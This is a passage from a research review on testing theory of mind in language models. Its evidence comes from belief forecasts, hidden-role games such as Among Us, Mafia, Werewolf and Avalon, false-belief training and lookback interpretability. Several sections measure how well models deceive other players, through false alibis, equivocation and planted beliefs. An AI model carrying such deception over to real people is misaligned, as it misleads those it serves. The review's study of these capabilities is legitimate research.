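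Asking for the belief did not reliably improve the forecasts either. The error was 0.059 with the belief report and 0.064 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. A small predictor trained on similar games had an error of 0.019 on the same observations. The observations therefore contained enough information for much better forecasts, although the predictor had the advantage of training on these opponents.

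In another test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's exact rules and had it update the opponent's state round by round, using its own previous answers. Its forecasts were within 0.001 of the true value in 52 of 54 decisions, so the difficulty was not the arithmetic.

Finally, the researchers tested GPT-5.4 on 54 decisions from six matches. It chose the best action 36 times (66.7%) when given the belief it had reported earlier, and 52 times (96.3%) when given the opponent's true belief. The true belief also reduced its forecast error from 0.043 to 0.015. GPT-5.4 made worse choices when the researchers substituted beliefs from other matches, so the content of the belief mattered.

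These results support Xie and colleagues' main conclusion that using a correct belief was easier for GPT-5.4 than inferring one. But using the belief in this game takes only one step. A hider avoids the place where it expects the seeker to look, and a seeker goes where it expects the hider to be, so in either role the model should choose the place its opponent does not expect. As the researchers acknowledge, a model could follow this rule without any wider understanding of how beliefs guide behaviour.

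The figures also come from separate tests, some of them very small. The 54 decisions come from only six matches, and decisions in the same match are not independent. The games were recorded, so the higher agreement does not show higher winnings in live play. Each of the main fine-tuning methods had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Many of the comparisons between open models combine older and newer runs with different software, prompts or answer-length limits, so the differences between model sizes do not isolate the effect of size.

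Because the game has only two actions and no conversation, very different ways of thinking can lead to the same move. Xie and colleagues suggest games in which a player who tracks beliefs would have to act differently from one who reacts to simple cues. Other researchers have asked models about beliefs during games that offer more varied choices, but the opponents' true beliefs are harder to know in those games.

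A belief report also may not show how the model chose its move. The model might track what its opponent expects but be bad at expressing it as a probability, or it might report a reasonable number that it doesn't use when choosing. Replacing true beliefs with beliefs from other matches changed about 10% of one fine-tuned model's actions but did not make them less accurate overall, so the model responded to the number without clearly benefiting when it was correct.

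### Empty answers and the wording of the rules

Even the payoff is informative only if the model chose the recorded moves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found that many of the recorded moves in their own benchmark were not the ones the models chose. They had collected 1,855 games among seven language models in February 2026 and published the results in March. A later version of the paper checks those results against the models' original answers and withdraws several of them.

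The main fault was a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Models that reason at length before answering often reached the limit and returned nothing. The program that read the answers then filled in a default move without flagging it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the default was to defect. Kimi K2 Thinking returned an empty answer in 1,498 of its 1,920 rounds, so it appeared to defect constantly against partners who kept cooperating. The original paper described this as strategic timing.

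When a model failed to answer in an auction, the program entered the bid that game theory recommends, so the model looked like a perfect player. These default moves also distorted the scores of models that had answered properly, because those models had played against them. In a bluffing game, easy wins against default moves raised the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points on a scale like the one used for chess.

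Xie and colleagues had some missing answers too, but they replaced them with random moves and reported how many there were. For instance, answers were missing in 30 of 1,000 rounds when the Gemma 4 model played as hider against ToM2 with extended reasoning. A random move has an expected payoff of zero in hide-and-seek, so it pulls a score towards zero and doesn't make a model look strategic. In their main comparisons of forecasts, they gave a missing answer the maximum error of 1.

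In the bluffing game, too, a wrong theoretical target can make ordinary behaviour look strategic. Each player gets a private number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least as high. The higher claim earns points, but a player can challenge the other's claim, and the challenger gains 4 points if it was a bluff and loses 2 if it was honest. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and the others are honest. A claim of 6 is then a bluff one time in three, so a challenge gains 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 points on average, and neither challenging nor holding back is better.

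Players with a number from 1 to 3 therefore bluff two thirds of the time in this equilibrium. The original paper used a target of 0.34, derived from payoffs that differed from the game's, and reported that the models' bluffing had settled within 4% of this target. The researchers recalculated the bluffing rate for the last two rounds from the raw records. It was 0.344 when they included default moves, which were never bluffs, and 0.515 when they counted only real answers.

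The models also did not bluff in the pattern the equilibrium requires. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in 50% of rounds when it had a 1, 82% when it had a 2 and 88% when it had a 3, although an equilibrium player would always be honest with a 3. For every model with enough valid answers, a single average bluffing rate predicted its later choices at least as well as any of the game-theoretic models. A high bluffing rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is reasoning about what its opponent believes.

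The wording of the rules had a large effect on one of the two models tested. In rounds with a low number, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time when the prompt told the game as a story, 67% when it used formal language, and 65% when it gave only the payoffs. Claude Haiku's rate stayed between 58% and 59% throughout. The original paper wrongly reported that bluffing disappeared under the new wordings, because its analysis program failed to find the relevant records and counted the missing data as zeros.

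These figures come from 10 games for each model and wording, and the prompts differed in more than style. Only the story version used the word "bluff", and only the others showed the range of claims available in that round, so it is unclear which change affected GPT-4o-mini. Some of Xie and colleagues' comparisons have a similar problem. One prompt asked a model playing the hider to predict its opponent's next "hiding action", even though the opponent was the seeker. When a model did worse with that prompt, the cause could have been the request to write out its reasoning or the confusing instruction.

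## Belief tests of models during card games and hidden-role games

The players in card games and hidden-role games are often language models rather than programmed opponents like those in hide-and-seek, so researchers have to ask for their beliefs during play. Some do this to improve an agent's decisions, and others to test whether a winning model has understood the other players. None of the players in these experiments earned a reward for its beliefs.

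### Writing down beliefs in card games

Suspicion-Agent (Guo and colleagues, 2023) prompts a language model to infer its opponent's intentions before it chooses a move. Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*, built on this approach in Guandan, a Chinese card game for two teams of two. With their plain prompt, a model compared its possible moves without considering how the other players were likely to act. In the first-order prompt, they told the model to infer from earlier moves which cards the other players might hold and how they tended to play. In the second-order prompt, they also asked it what its opponents believed about its intentions. A separate program, trained by reinforcement learning, narrowed the choice to a few strong moves.

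A team gains 4 points if its players finish first and second, and the other team loses 4. Against DanZero+, a strong program trained by reinforcement learning, GPT-4 Turbo averaged −2.97 with the plain prompt, −3.14 with the first-order prompt and −0.88 with the second-order prompt. All seven models in the study did best against DanZero+ with the second-order prompt.

However, six of the seven also did better with the second-order prompt than with the plain one when their opponents moved at random. A random opponent has no beliefs about anyone's intentions, so modelling its beliefs cannot explain this improvement. The longer prompt may have made the model analyse earlier moves more carefully or helped it coordinate with its partner.

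In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Suspicion-Agent with other methods in three games: Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker with six cards; Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about hidden dice; and Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. Each agent played 60 games against each of six programmed opponents. The table shows some of the average payoffs per game.

| Agent | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
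|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 0.778 | 0.217 | 1.444 |
| Suspicion-Agent | 0.717 | 0.222 | 2.247 |
| Model given an estimate of the opponent's style | 0.928 | 0.200 | 2.050 |
| Model given an equilibrium strategy | 0.953 | 0.394 | 1.411 |
| SAGE | 1.139 | 0.494 | 2.744 |

Reasoning about the opponent helped a lot in Goofspiel but made almost no difference in Liar's Dice. SAGE combines an estimate of the opponent's style with an equilibrium strategy, which gives the model a sound starting point against any opponent. It also gives the model reminders of what it may have missed in similar earlier situations.

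To estimate the opponent's style, SAGE keeps a probability for each of several styles, such as bluffing often or playing cautiously:

b_t(z) = α b_all(z) + (1 − α) b_cur(z)

Here b_all(z) is the probability of style z based on all earlier play, b_cur(z) is the probability based on recent play, and α sets the balance between them. If the whole history gives bluffing a probability of 0.8, recent play gives it 0.2 and α is 0.5, the combined estimate is 0.5. This is a first-order belief about how the opponent plays, so SAGE's results do not show that second-order beliefs help. Chen and colleagues added this structure partly because, with free-form reasoning, a model's estimate of the chance of an opponent's move could vary from 10% to 90% in the same situation.

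A model also needs some record of earlier games to learn an opponent's style. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) describes a study of Texas Hold'em in which agents began to model their opponents over repeated hands only if they had persistent memory. A test that gives a model one hand at a time could therefore miss this ability. But more history is not always better. In Leduc Hold'em, Chen and colleagues found that irrelevant earlier games caused most of the variation in a model's decisions.

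### Suspicion before and after a meeting

Card players can win without changing anyone's beliefs, and so can imposters in Among Us, who may avoid notice until time runs out. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) introduces AmongUs-X, a benchmark designed to measure deception separately from winning. It covers 21 models and more than 8,700 games, each with one or two imposters. The models play from prompts alone, unlike Sarkar and colleagues' trained crewmates.

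Every living player reports its beliefs twice per meeting, once before anyone speaks and again just before the vote. It estimates the probability that each of the other players is an imposter, and how likely it is to vote for each player or abstain. For the 11 open-weight models, the program also asks whether each player is the imposter and reads the model's probabilities for answering yes and no.

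The benchmark has eight measures:

| Measure | How the program calculates it |
|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | Mean squared error of a player's beliefs about who the imposters are |
| Deceptive efficacy | Crewmates' average suspicion of an imposter before the discussion, minus their average suspicion afterwards |
| Social influence | Change in the other players' average voting intentions during the meeting |
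| Belief volatility | Change in one player's beliefs during the meeting |
| Consensus within a side | How far a side's voting intentions concentrate on one target |
| Alibi grounding | Overlap between the rooms a player claims to have visited and those it did visit |
| Zero-shot coordination | How far apart teammates stay, combined with how much their claimed rooms overlap |
| Objective-viability tradeoff | Progress towards the role's goal, combined with how long the player survives |

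Mirakhor calls all eight measures theory-of-mind metrics, but alibi grounding, zero-shot coordination and the objective-viability tradeoff use only claims and actions. The other five use players' reports of whom they suspect or how they intend to vote. None of the eight uses reports of what a player thinks another player believes, so the benchmark does not test second-order beliefs directly.

Detection accuracy is easiest to interpret when compared with the score for a uniform guess. Suppose a crewmate faces four other players, one of whom is the imposter. If it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the imposter and 0.1 to each of the others, its mean squared error is (0.3² + 3 × 0.1²)/4 = 0.03. If it assigns 0.25 to everyone, its error is about 0.19. Mirakhor's charts show 1 minus the error, so even a crewmate that guesses uniformly gets a detection score of 0.81.

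Deceptive efficacy is positive if crewmates' average suspicion of an imposter falls during a meeting. If three crewmates' suspicions go from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the average rises by 0.1, so the imposter scores −0.1.

In games between different models, a model's rating as a crewmate, which comes from its win rate, correlated at 0.81 with its detection score. Its rating as an imposter correlated at only 0.22 with its deceptive efficacy. Mirakhor concludes that ratings based on wins do not capture imposters' deception at all. That conclusion is too strong, because with 20 models a 95% confidence interval for the lower correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.60. Still, a difference this large between the two correlations is unlikely to be due to chance.

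The imposters' ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the objective-viability tradeoff. This correlation partly follows from the game's rules, since imposters win by killing crewmates and surviving. Larger open models were better at detection than smaller ones but no better at deception.

When each model played against copies of itself, discussion increased the crewmates' average suspicion of the imposters for all 21 models. The imposters' own messages may not have caused the increase, because suspicion will rise however well an imposter lies if a crewmate who saw the murder speaks up. An imposter that limits a likely rise of 0.5 to 0.1 has lied effectively but still scores −0.1. Social influence has a similar problem, because a speaker gets credit for changes caused by everyone else's messages. Sarkar and colleagues avoided this in their version of the game by polling the crewmates after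 each message.

Mirakhor's simulator also intervenes in the conversation. It gives imposters a list of plausible lies and makes them rewrite messages that would give them away. With this check, 54.6% of imposters' messages contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% without it. But the simulator also checks where players say they were against its own records, and tells listeners when it detects a lie. Unless it limits these warnings to what a listener could have known, giving a false alibi would be risky, and the warnings alone could explain why discussion hurt the imposters.

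*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) also found little benefit from deception. In 1,100 games of Among Us, agents mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. They equivocated more under social pressure, but this rarely improved their win rates. An earlier benchmark, *Among Us* (2025), rates models by "Deception Elo", named after the chess rating. If Mirakhor's results hold up, a high rating based on wins should not by itself count as evidence that a model changes what others believe.

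### Calibration and repeated questions

These results depend on the players' reports reflecting something stable. Mirakhor argues that they do because the stated probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the players given a 0.3 chance of being an imposter are imposters. In games between different models, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was between 0.005 and 0.018 for each model. These small gaps are limited evidence, since always giving the same probability would produce a gap of only 0.022.

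When models played copies of themselves, the gap was between 0.05 and 0.11 for stated probabilities and between 0.22 and 0.42 for the probabilities of yes and no. Mirakhor attributes the larger gaps to smaller samples of 2,500 to 9,000 predictions per model. But if 2,500 predictions were independent, chance would add at most about 0.03 to the gap. The two kinds of report correlated at only 0.34 in these games, so a researcher's conclusion about what a model believes could depend on which kind they used.

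*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) also found overconfidence in models playing Mafia, a game much like Werewolf. After each public message, every living player privately answers questions about the others. The program asks these questions in a copy of the player's conversation, so the player does not see the questions or its answers when it next acts.

In 30 games played in Russian by a DeepSeek model, innocent players made 722 guesses about roles with a stated confidence of at least 80%. Their average confidence was 89.6%, but only 61.4% of the guesses were right. This could still be consistent with Mirakhor's figures, because an average over all predictions can look good if most of them assign low probabilities to innocent players, even if the confident accusations are often wrong.

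Karpov and colleagues also asked for the most suspicious player five times at each of nine saved points in the games. Of the 90 pairs of answers from the same point, 42 disagreed. All the disagreements came from introductions and night phases, when players may have had little evidence. The answers always agreed at the three points taken from discussion and voting, but three points are too few to show that such reports are generally stable.

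### Beliefs about being suspected

MafiaScope also tests second-order beliefs by asking players who they think suspects them. Karpov and colleagues compared each prediction with the other player's report about the predictor's role at the same moment. The agents seem to overestimate how often others suspect them. In 5,301 such pairs, players predicted suspicion 1,105 times, while the other player's report indicated it 420 times, a ratio of 2.6. The ratio was 1.5 and 1.6 in two other sets of games.

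The researchers may have undercounted suspicion, however, because they counted a player as suspicious of another only if it labelled the other a Mafia member with at least 50% confidence. In one sample game, Bailey ranks Gray as the most suspicious player and later votes against Gray, but still labels Gray a villager with 75% confidence. If Gray had predicted that Bailey suspected it, the comparison would have counted the prediction as wrong. The totals also don't show how often players correctly identified who suspected them.

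In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go a level deeper and ask what a suspect wants others to believe. They created 250 games of a simplified Avalon, with three good players and two evil ones. In most games, language models wrote the dialogue according to assigned tactics, such as half-truths or reverse accusations. After every round, one good player, the Investigator, considers what would explain each other player's behaviour if that player were good and if they were evil. It then chooses a level of suspicion for each player and says what that player believes.

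If the model strongly suspects a player, it also says what that player wants it to believe and why. For example, it infers that one suspect hopes ambiguity will delay an accusation. Saad and colleagues call this a second-order belief. By the count used here, it is third-order, and it involves the suspect's intention as well as a belief.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on these analyses. In 25 new games, their best version identified evil players better than the untrained model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and matched Claude Opus 5.5. These games came from the same process as the training data, so the model may have learned some of that process's patterns. Every trained version also did better than the untrained model in a more demanding test on 20 games played by people.

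Training on the analyses improved detection, but comparing the trained model with one not trained on them cannot show that the beliefs attributed to suspects were responsible, because the analyses also teach the model to use mission results and compare explanations. The Investigator says what a suspect wants it to believe only after deciding that its suspicion is strong, so this step could influence the final verdict but not the initial suspicion. Training another version on the same analyses with only these beliefs removed would measure their contribution.

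### A player who wants to look guilty

In an ordinary game of Werewolf, a villager can do well just by voting against whoever seems most suspicious. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins only if the others vote it out, in which case both other sides lose. A suspicious player might therefore be the Jester, whom the villagers should not vote out, rather than a werewolf.

The game runs on software from WOLF, a 2025 Werewolf benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues. After each statement, the speaker privately labels it as honest or deceptive, and the other players rate how suspicious it was from 0 to 1. Mittal updates each player's suspicion of the speaker as follows:

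new suspicion = 0.7 × latest rating + 0.3 × old suspicion

One odd remark can outweigh everything a player has said before. For example, if the old suspicion is 0.2 and the latest rating is 0.8, the new suspicion is 0.62.

Joshi reports that werewolves in WOLF's games made deceptive statements on 31% of turns. When other players called a statement deceptive, they were right 71–73% of the time, but their overall accuracy was about 52%. These figures depend on speakers labelling their own statements correctly.

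Mittal ran 60 games with six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and a Jester. In each game, a single model (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 or Llama 3.3 70B) played every role. All three models were old by the time the paper appeared in June 2026. In half of the games, the Jester could read notes on what had worked in earlier games. The Jester won 55% of all games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. The headline Jester win rate of 60–70% holds for only four of the six combinations of model and access to notes. Without notes, the Jester won 30% of games with DeepSeek and 40% with Llama.

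Werewolves played by GPT-4.1 voted to remove the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, even though removing the Jester would make them lose. They should have been the players least likely to make this mistake, because they know who their partner is and can tell that any other suspicious player is either an innocent villager or the Jester.

Mittal repeated the GPT-4.1 games with randomly assigned roles and about 30 games per condition. With notes, the Jester's win rate rose from 63% to 93%. In the original experiment, which used only ten games per condition, the notes had seemed to make the Jester slightly worse.

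When Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager, the villagers won all 11 games, compared with 35% of similar games with a Jester. He interprets the difference as a direct measure of failure to reason about a third side's incentives. But the Jester also makes the game harder in other ways. Villagers who vote out the wrong person in ordinary Werewolf can try again the next day, while voting out the Jester ends the game. The Jester also deliberately draws attention away from the werewolves.

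A better result would not prove that a werewolf understood the Jester's aims either, because the werewolf could follow a simple rule of never voting for whichever player, other than its partner, looks most suspicious. The Jester's own task is a better test of second-order belief, because the Jester has to look guilty to the villagers without seeming to do so on purpose. Mittal found that only DeepSeek's notes described this strategy. According to one of them, the Jester should look like a werewolf by voting against the consensus, but only after the main suspect has gone.

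### Stated beliefs and actions

In 176 of 204 votes (86%) in MafiaScope's main set of games, agents voted against the player they had just named as most suspicious. Choosing at random among the living players would have matched 23.5% of the time. Agreement ranged from 28 of 47 votes (60%) in a mixed set of DeepSeek games to 452 of 456 (99%) with GPT-4o-mini.

High agreement does not show that the stated belief caused the vote. Both answers come from the same conversation, and a player that intends to follow the majority might name the majority's target when asked whom it suspects. Exceptions are also hard to explain. For example, Gray labelled Logan as Mafia and Bailey as a villager just before one vote, then voted against Bailey.

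Joshi found a case in which actions followed beliefs but the beliefs were almost always wrong. He tested models on a chess variant in which each side has one royal piece, can secretly transfer that status to another piece, and wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of pieces it had given at least a 0.5 probability of being royal, and it was right once. At captures, its mean squared error was 0.145, compared with 0.020 for spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's pieces.

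The count of 1 in 62 partly reflects how the game works. A correct capture ends the game, but a model can make several wrong ones before that. A piece that the opponent leaves open to capture is also less likely to be royal. The model gave its move and its probabilities in the same answer, so it may have chosen an attractive capture and then reported a belief that justified it. Four other combinations of model and settings showed a weaker version of the pattern, but each had only 8 to 24 confident captures.

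Asking a model about its beliefs could change how it plays if it sees its own answers. MafiaScope should prevent this by asking the questions in copied conversations. Karpov and colleagues tested this with 120 games that included the private questions and 120 that did not. The Mafia won 84 games with the questions and 89 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the Mafia's win rate with the questions runs from −15 to +7 percentage points, so a moderate effect is still possible. The comparison also does not show what would happen if agents could see their answers.

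In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added belief summaries to players' prompts. A separate program produced the beliefs, using fixed rules to update the probability of each role after votes, claims and deaths. In nine-player Werewolf, the good side won 20.5% of 200 games without the summaries and 39.0% of 200 games in which every player had them.

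The summaries may have helped by discouraging rash decisions. The good side includes a witch, who can poison one player. Without the summaries, witches used the poison 29 times and killed a good player 22 times. With them, they used it 11 times and killed a good player 4 times.

Players acted against their summary's main suspect only about 21% of the time. This figure understates how closely players on the good side followed the summaries, because it includes werewolves, whose main suspect is often a teammate they want to protect. When only the good side had summaries, the figure was 37%. A prompt that urged players more strongly to follow the summaries raised agreement only from 25% to 28% and did not improve the good side's results.

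The results for each side are harder to explain. The good side won 25.3% of games when only its own players had the summaries and 31.3% when only the werewolves had them. This difference could be chance, but a summary of likely roles should not make werewolves win less often. Gao and colleagues therefore do not claim that the content of the beliefs caused the improvement. In their comparison without summaries, players still received the rest of a prompt written for players who had them, which may have affected play. Giving players summaries from a different game would help to show whether the content matters. Xie and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-5.4, substituting beliefs from other matches.

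## Belief questions in stories and tasks that require planting a belief

In a live game, researchers often cannot tell whether a player's answer to a belief question is right, because nobody knows for certain what the other players believe. Stories avoid this problem because a program that writes a story about people entering rooms and moving objects can also work out what each character saw and therefore believes. The program can then test a model on those beliefs, as in the false-belief test, and reward correct answers during training. In 2025, two groups trained small models this way and came to very different conclusions.

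### Reinforcement learning on false-belief stories

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (first released as ToM-RL), trained five versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Of their 3,200 training questions, 2,000 came from the program that generates Hi-ToM, a benchmark in which characters take turns to move an object and leave the room. The other 1,200 came from ExploreToM, a benchmark with more varied plots. A Hi-ToM question might ask where the object is, where one character thinks it is, or where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks it is, which is a fourth-order belief. The researchers trained on Hi-ToM questions up to the third order and kept the fourth-order ones for testing.

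The reinforcement learning used GRPO. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2, and the model gained or lost another point for the format. For comparison, the researchers trained each model by supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers without any reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the five models, with GPT-4o for reference.

| Model | Fourth-order Hi-ToM | ToMi | ExploreToM in natural prose |
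|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 billion, untrained | 23.8 | 29.4 | 55.0 |
| 0.5 billion, reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 54.3 | 72.6 |
| 0.5 billion, fine-tuning on answers | 88.2 | 77.8 | 69.9 |
| 7 billion, untrained | 28.8 | 54.7 | 45.4 |
| 7 billion, reinforcement learning | 82.8 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| 7 billion, fine-tuning on answers | 94.0 | 80.9 | 78.0 |

The gains carried over to questions of a higher order than any in training, and to ToMi, a benchmark the models had not trained on. But it seems unlikely that a model with half a billion parameters had learned to follow four nested beliefs better than GPT-4o. The smaller models also wrote shorter reasoning as their scores rose, which Lu and colleagues call reasoning collapse. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 88% shorter while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%.

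Reinforcement learning had a different effect on a 7-billion-parameter version built for long texts, which reached 94.5% on the fourth-order questions. This model kept writing out who had seen what, and GPT-4.1 rated its reasoning at 0.72 out of 1, up from 0.52 before training. When the researchers gave this reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, that model's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, or to 77.3% when they removed the last sentence. The reasoning therefore contained useful information, although the answer may sometimes have appeared earlier in the text.

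Fine-tuning on answers alone worked about as well, even with a quarter of the data, so Lu and colleagues ask in the revised paper whether these benchmarks require explicit reasoning about minds. They suggest that the generated stories contain patterns a model can exploit. For example, the answer is "yes" for 22% of ExploreToM questions and "no" for only 4%. Their models can't have learned that bias, because the training data excluded yes-or-no questions, but they may have learned other patterns. Unlike reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on answers also reduced the models' scores on a mathematics test almost to zero.

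### Narrow gains in a second study

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested transfer more severely. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on every combination of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave, using 900 questions from each dataset. They held out two sets for testing: OpenToM, whose longer stories were written by a language model, and FANToM questions that require listing everyone who knows a certain fact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

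| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Each model improved greatly on the tasks it was trained on but hardly at all on others. Even the model that scored 91.5% on FANToM's ordinary questions was no better than before at listing the people who knew something in the same kind of conversation. The gain on the ordinary questions is also less impressive than it looks, because they have only two possible answers. The untrained model's 27% was much worse than guessing, so it could have improved a lot just by switching which answer it usually gave.

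Sarangi and Salam found the same large gain on fourth-order questions as Lu and colleagues, but take it as evidence against understanding. Before training, the model got 65.8% of first-order questions right and 34.2% of fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it got 73.3% and 94.2%, so it now did best on the questions that had been hardest. A version trained only on fourth-order questions fell to 35.0% on first-order ones.

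A sample story in Lu and colleagues' appendix suggests how this could happen. Five people enter a playroom. Olivia puts a tangerine in the blue pantry and leaves, followed by Chloe and then Oliver. Lily and Avery each move the tangerine before they go. Later everyone except Chloe comes back, and they move it again. The question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is, and the answer is the blue pantry, where it was when Chloe left. A model can find this answer by looking for the last place these four people all saw the tangerine together, without nesting one belief inside another.

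When a question names four of the five characters, the first of those four to leave must be the first or second person to leave overall. The answer is then usually one of the tangerine's early locations. A first-order question names only one character, who might have left at any point. A model that had learned to favour early locations would therefore do well on fourth-order questions and badly on first-order ones. Neither group tested this explanation, and it would not apply to stories in which characters also tell each other things.

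The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both groups used Qwen2.5 at 7 billion parameters, so size does not explain the difference. Lu and colleagues' transfer tests stayed fairly close to the training data: questions from the same generator with one more level of belief, the same kind of plot in fuller prose, and another benchmark about objects moved while people are away. OpenToM also has questions about other things, such as how full a container is, and the FANToM lists require a different form of answer. The models may have learned rules that work for one family of stories. Testing each group's models on the other's held-out questions would check this. Sarangi and Salam's title makes a broader claim than results from a single model can support, but those results are a good reason not to assume that a high Hi-ToM score reflects a general ability.

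### The case against testing answers

Riemer and colleagues argue that belief questions would be a poor test of language models even without such shortcuts. When a child says that Sally will look in the basket, we assume the child would use the same understanding when playing with Sally. Researchers have found that language models lack this consistency, since they can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how they reached a decision. We therefore learn little from a benchmark that collects only answers about whether a model will adapt to the people it deals with. Riemer and colleagues call such benchmarks broken and want separate tests of adaptation.

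Their further experiments with rock-paper-scissors separate the two abilities. They told Llama 3 70B what its opponent was about to play in each round, so it had nothing to predict, but it still fell 0.238 points a round short of perfect play. A simple program that recorded which moves had scored well, and started without knowing the payoffs or the opponent, fell only 0.083 short. Telling the model to maximise its reward reduced its shortfall to 0.153, and removing the table of payoffs from the prompt reduced it further, to 0.103. Because removing the table helped, the model's difficulty may have been more with long prompts than with other agents.

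One reply to Riemer and colleagues is that answering belief questions is a necessary but not sufficient part of theory of mind, because an agent cannot respond to a belief it has not worked out. In the hide-and-seek experiments, for example, GPT-5.4's main weakness was inferring its opponent's beliefs, and asking it about those beliefs exposes this weakness directly.

But a model can also play better than its stated predictions would suggest. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Against an opponent that always made the same move, the model predicted that move just 63.7% of the time, yet it fell only 0.074 points short of perfect play. If it had acted on its stated predictions, it would have fallen 0.544 points short. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, against a partner that responded to its moves, the same model predicted 88.9%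 of the partner's choices but still played far worse than the simple program.

The reply therefore holds only in a weaker form. A model that adapts to someone must have picked up the relevant information somehow, but it may be unable to state it when asked. Riemer and colleagues accept that correct answers may be enough when a model only advises a person who makes the decision. "Broken" seems too strong a word for benchmarks that can still reveal a failure to infer beliefs, though passing one is weak evidence about behaviour.

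Muchovej, Royka and colleagues raise a related objection in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is supposed to involve a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and benchmarks don't test whether a language model has one. Researchers can also investigate this by examining what happens inside a model when it answers.

### Lookbacks inside the model

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with three open models, mainly Llama 3 70B. They wrote simple stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The correct answer to what Carla believes the cup contains is "coffee", but for Bob it is "unknown" if he did not see her fill it.

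A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Prakash and colleagues copied these numbers from one story into the same position in another, then checked how the answer changed. In their second story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea. They took the numbers at the last token before the answer in this story and put them into the model while it processed the first story.

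When they copied the numbers from any layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea", so by then the numbers contained the answer itself. When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is not the right answer to either question. Those numbers must have carried something like "the drink mentioned first", which was tea in the second story but beer in the first.

The researchers call this process a lookback. As the model reads, it marks each character, container and drink as first or second, and stores the marks for the character and container alongside the drink. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model looks back for the drink stored with matching marks, which identifies the answer as the second drink. It then looks back again to retrieve the word for that drink. The effects were consistent across the 80 stories the researchers used for each experiment, all of which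 the model had already answered correctly.

Another lookback deals with who can see whom. The researchers added a sentence stating that Bob could not observe Carla, and the model answered "unknown" when asked what he thought was in her cup. They then replaced the model's activations for that sentence with those from a story in which he could observe her. Doing this between layers 10 and 23 made the model name the drink instead. After layer 31, replacing the activations for the question had the same effect. In the layers between, they had to replace both, which suggests that the model looks back from the question to the sentence about visibility in those layers.

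These experiments are better evidence than a correct answer, because they show that information about what a character saw helps cause the answer. But the questions concern only first-order beliefs, such as what Bob thinks is in the cup, and the stories require little reasoning about his mind. Neither character changes the other's drink, so each is either right or ignorant and never has a false belief. In the stories without a sentence about visibility, a model could answer by retrieving who filled what. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in stories from another benchmark, BigToM. They acknowledge that two-character stories are not enough to determine exactly what the model retrieves when one character can see the other.

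The model also doesn't have to act on Bob's belief, only report it. In a hidden-role game, a player has to work out for itself who saw what, then choose a move based on that. Researchers could try the same intervention there by altering the model's internal record of whether another player witnessed a murder, then checking whether the model accuses someone different.

### Making a character believe something

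Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave the model a belief to produce and let it arrange the events. This reverses the usual test, in which the model is told the events and asked what a character believes. The model could move characters in and out of rooms, move objects between rooms and containers, and change an object's state, such as the temperature of a minibar. The characters obeyed every instruction and believed what they saw.

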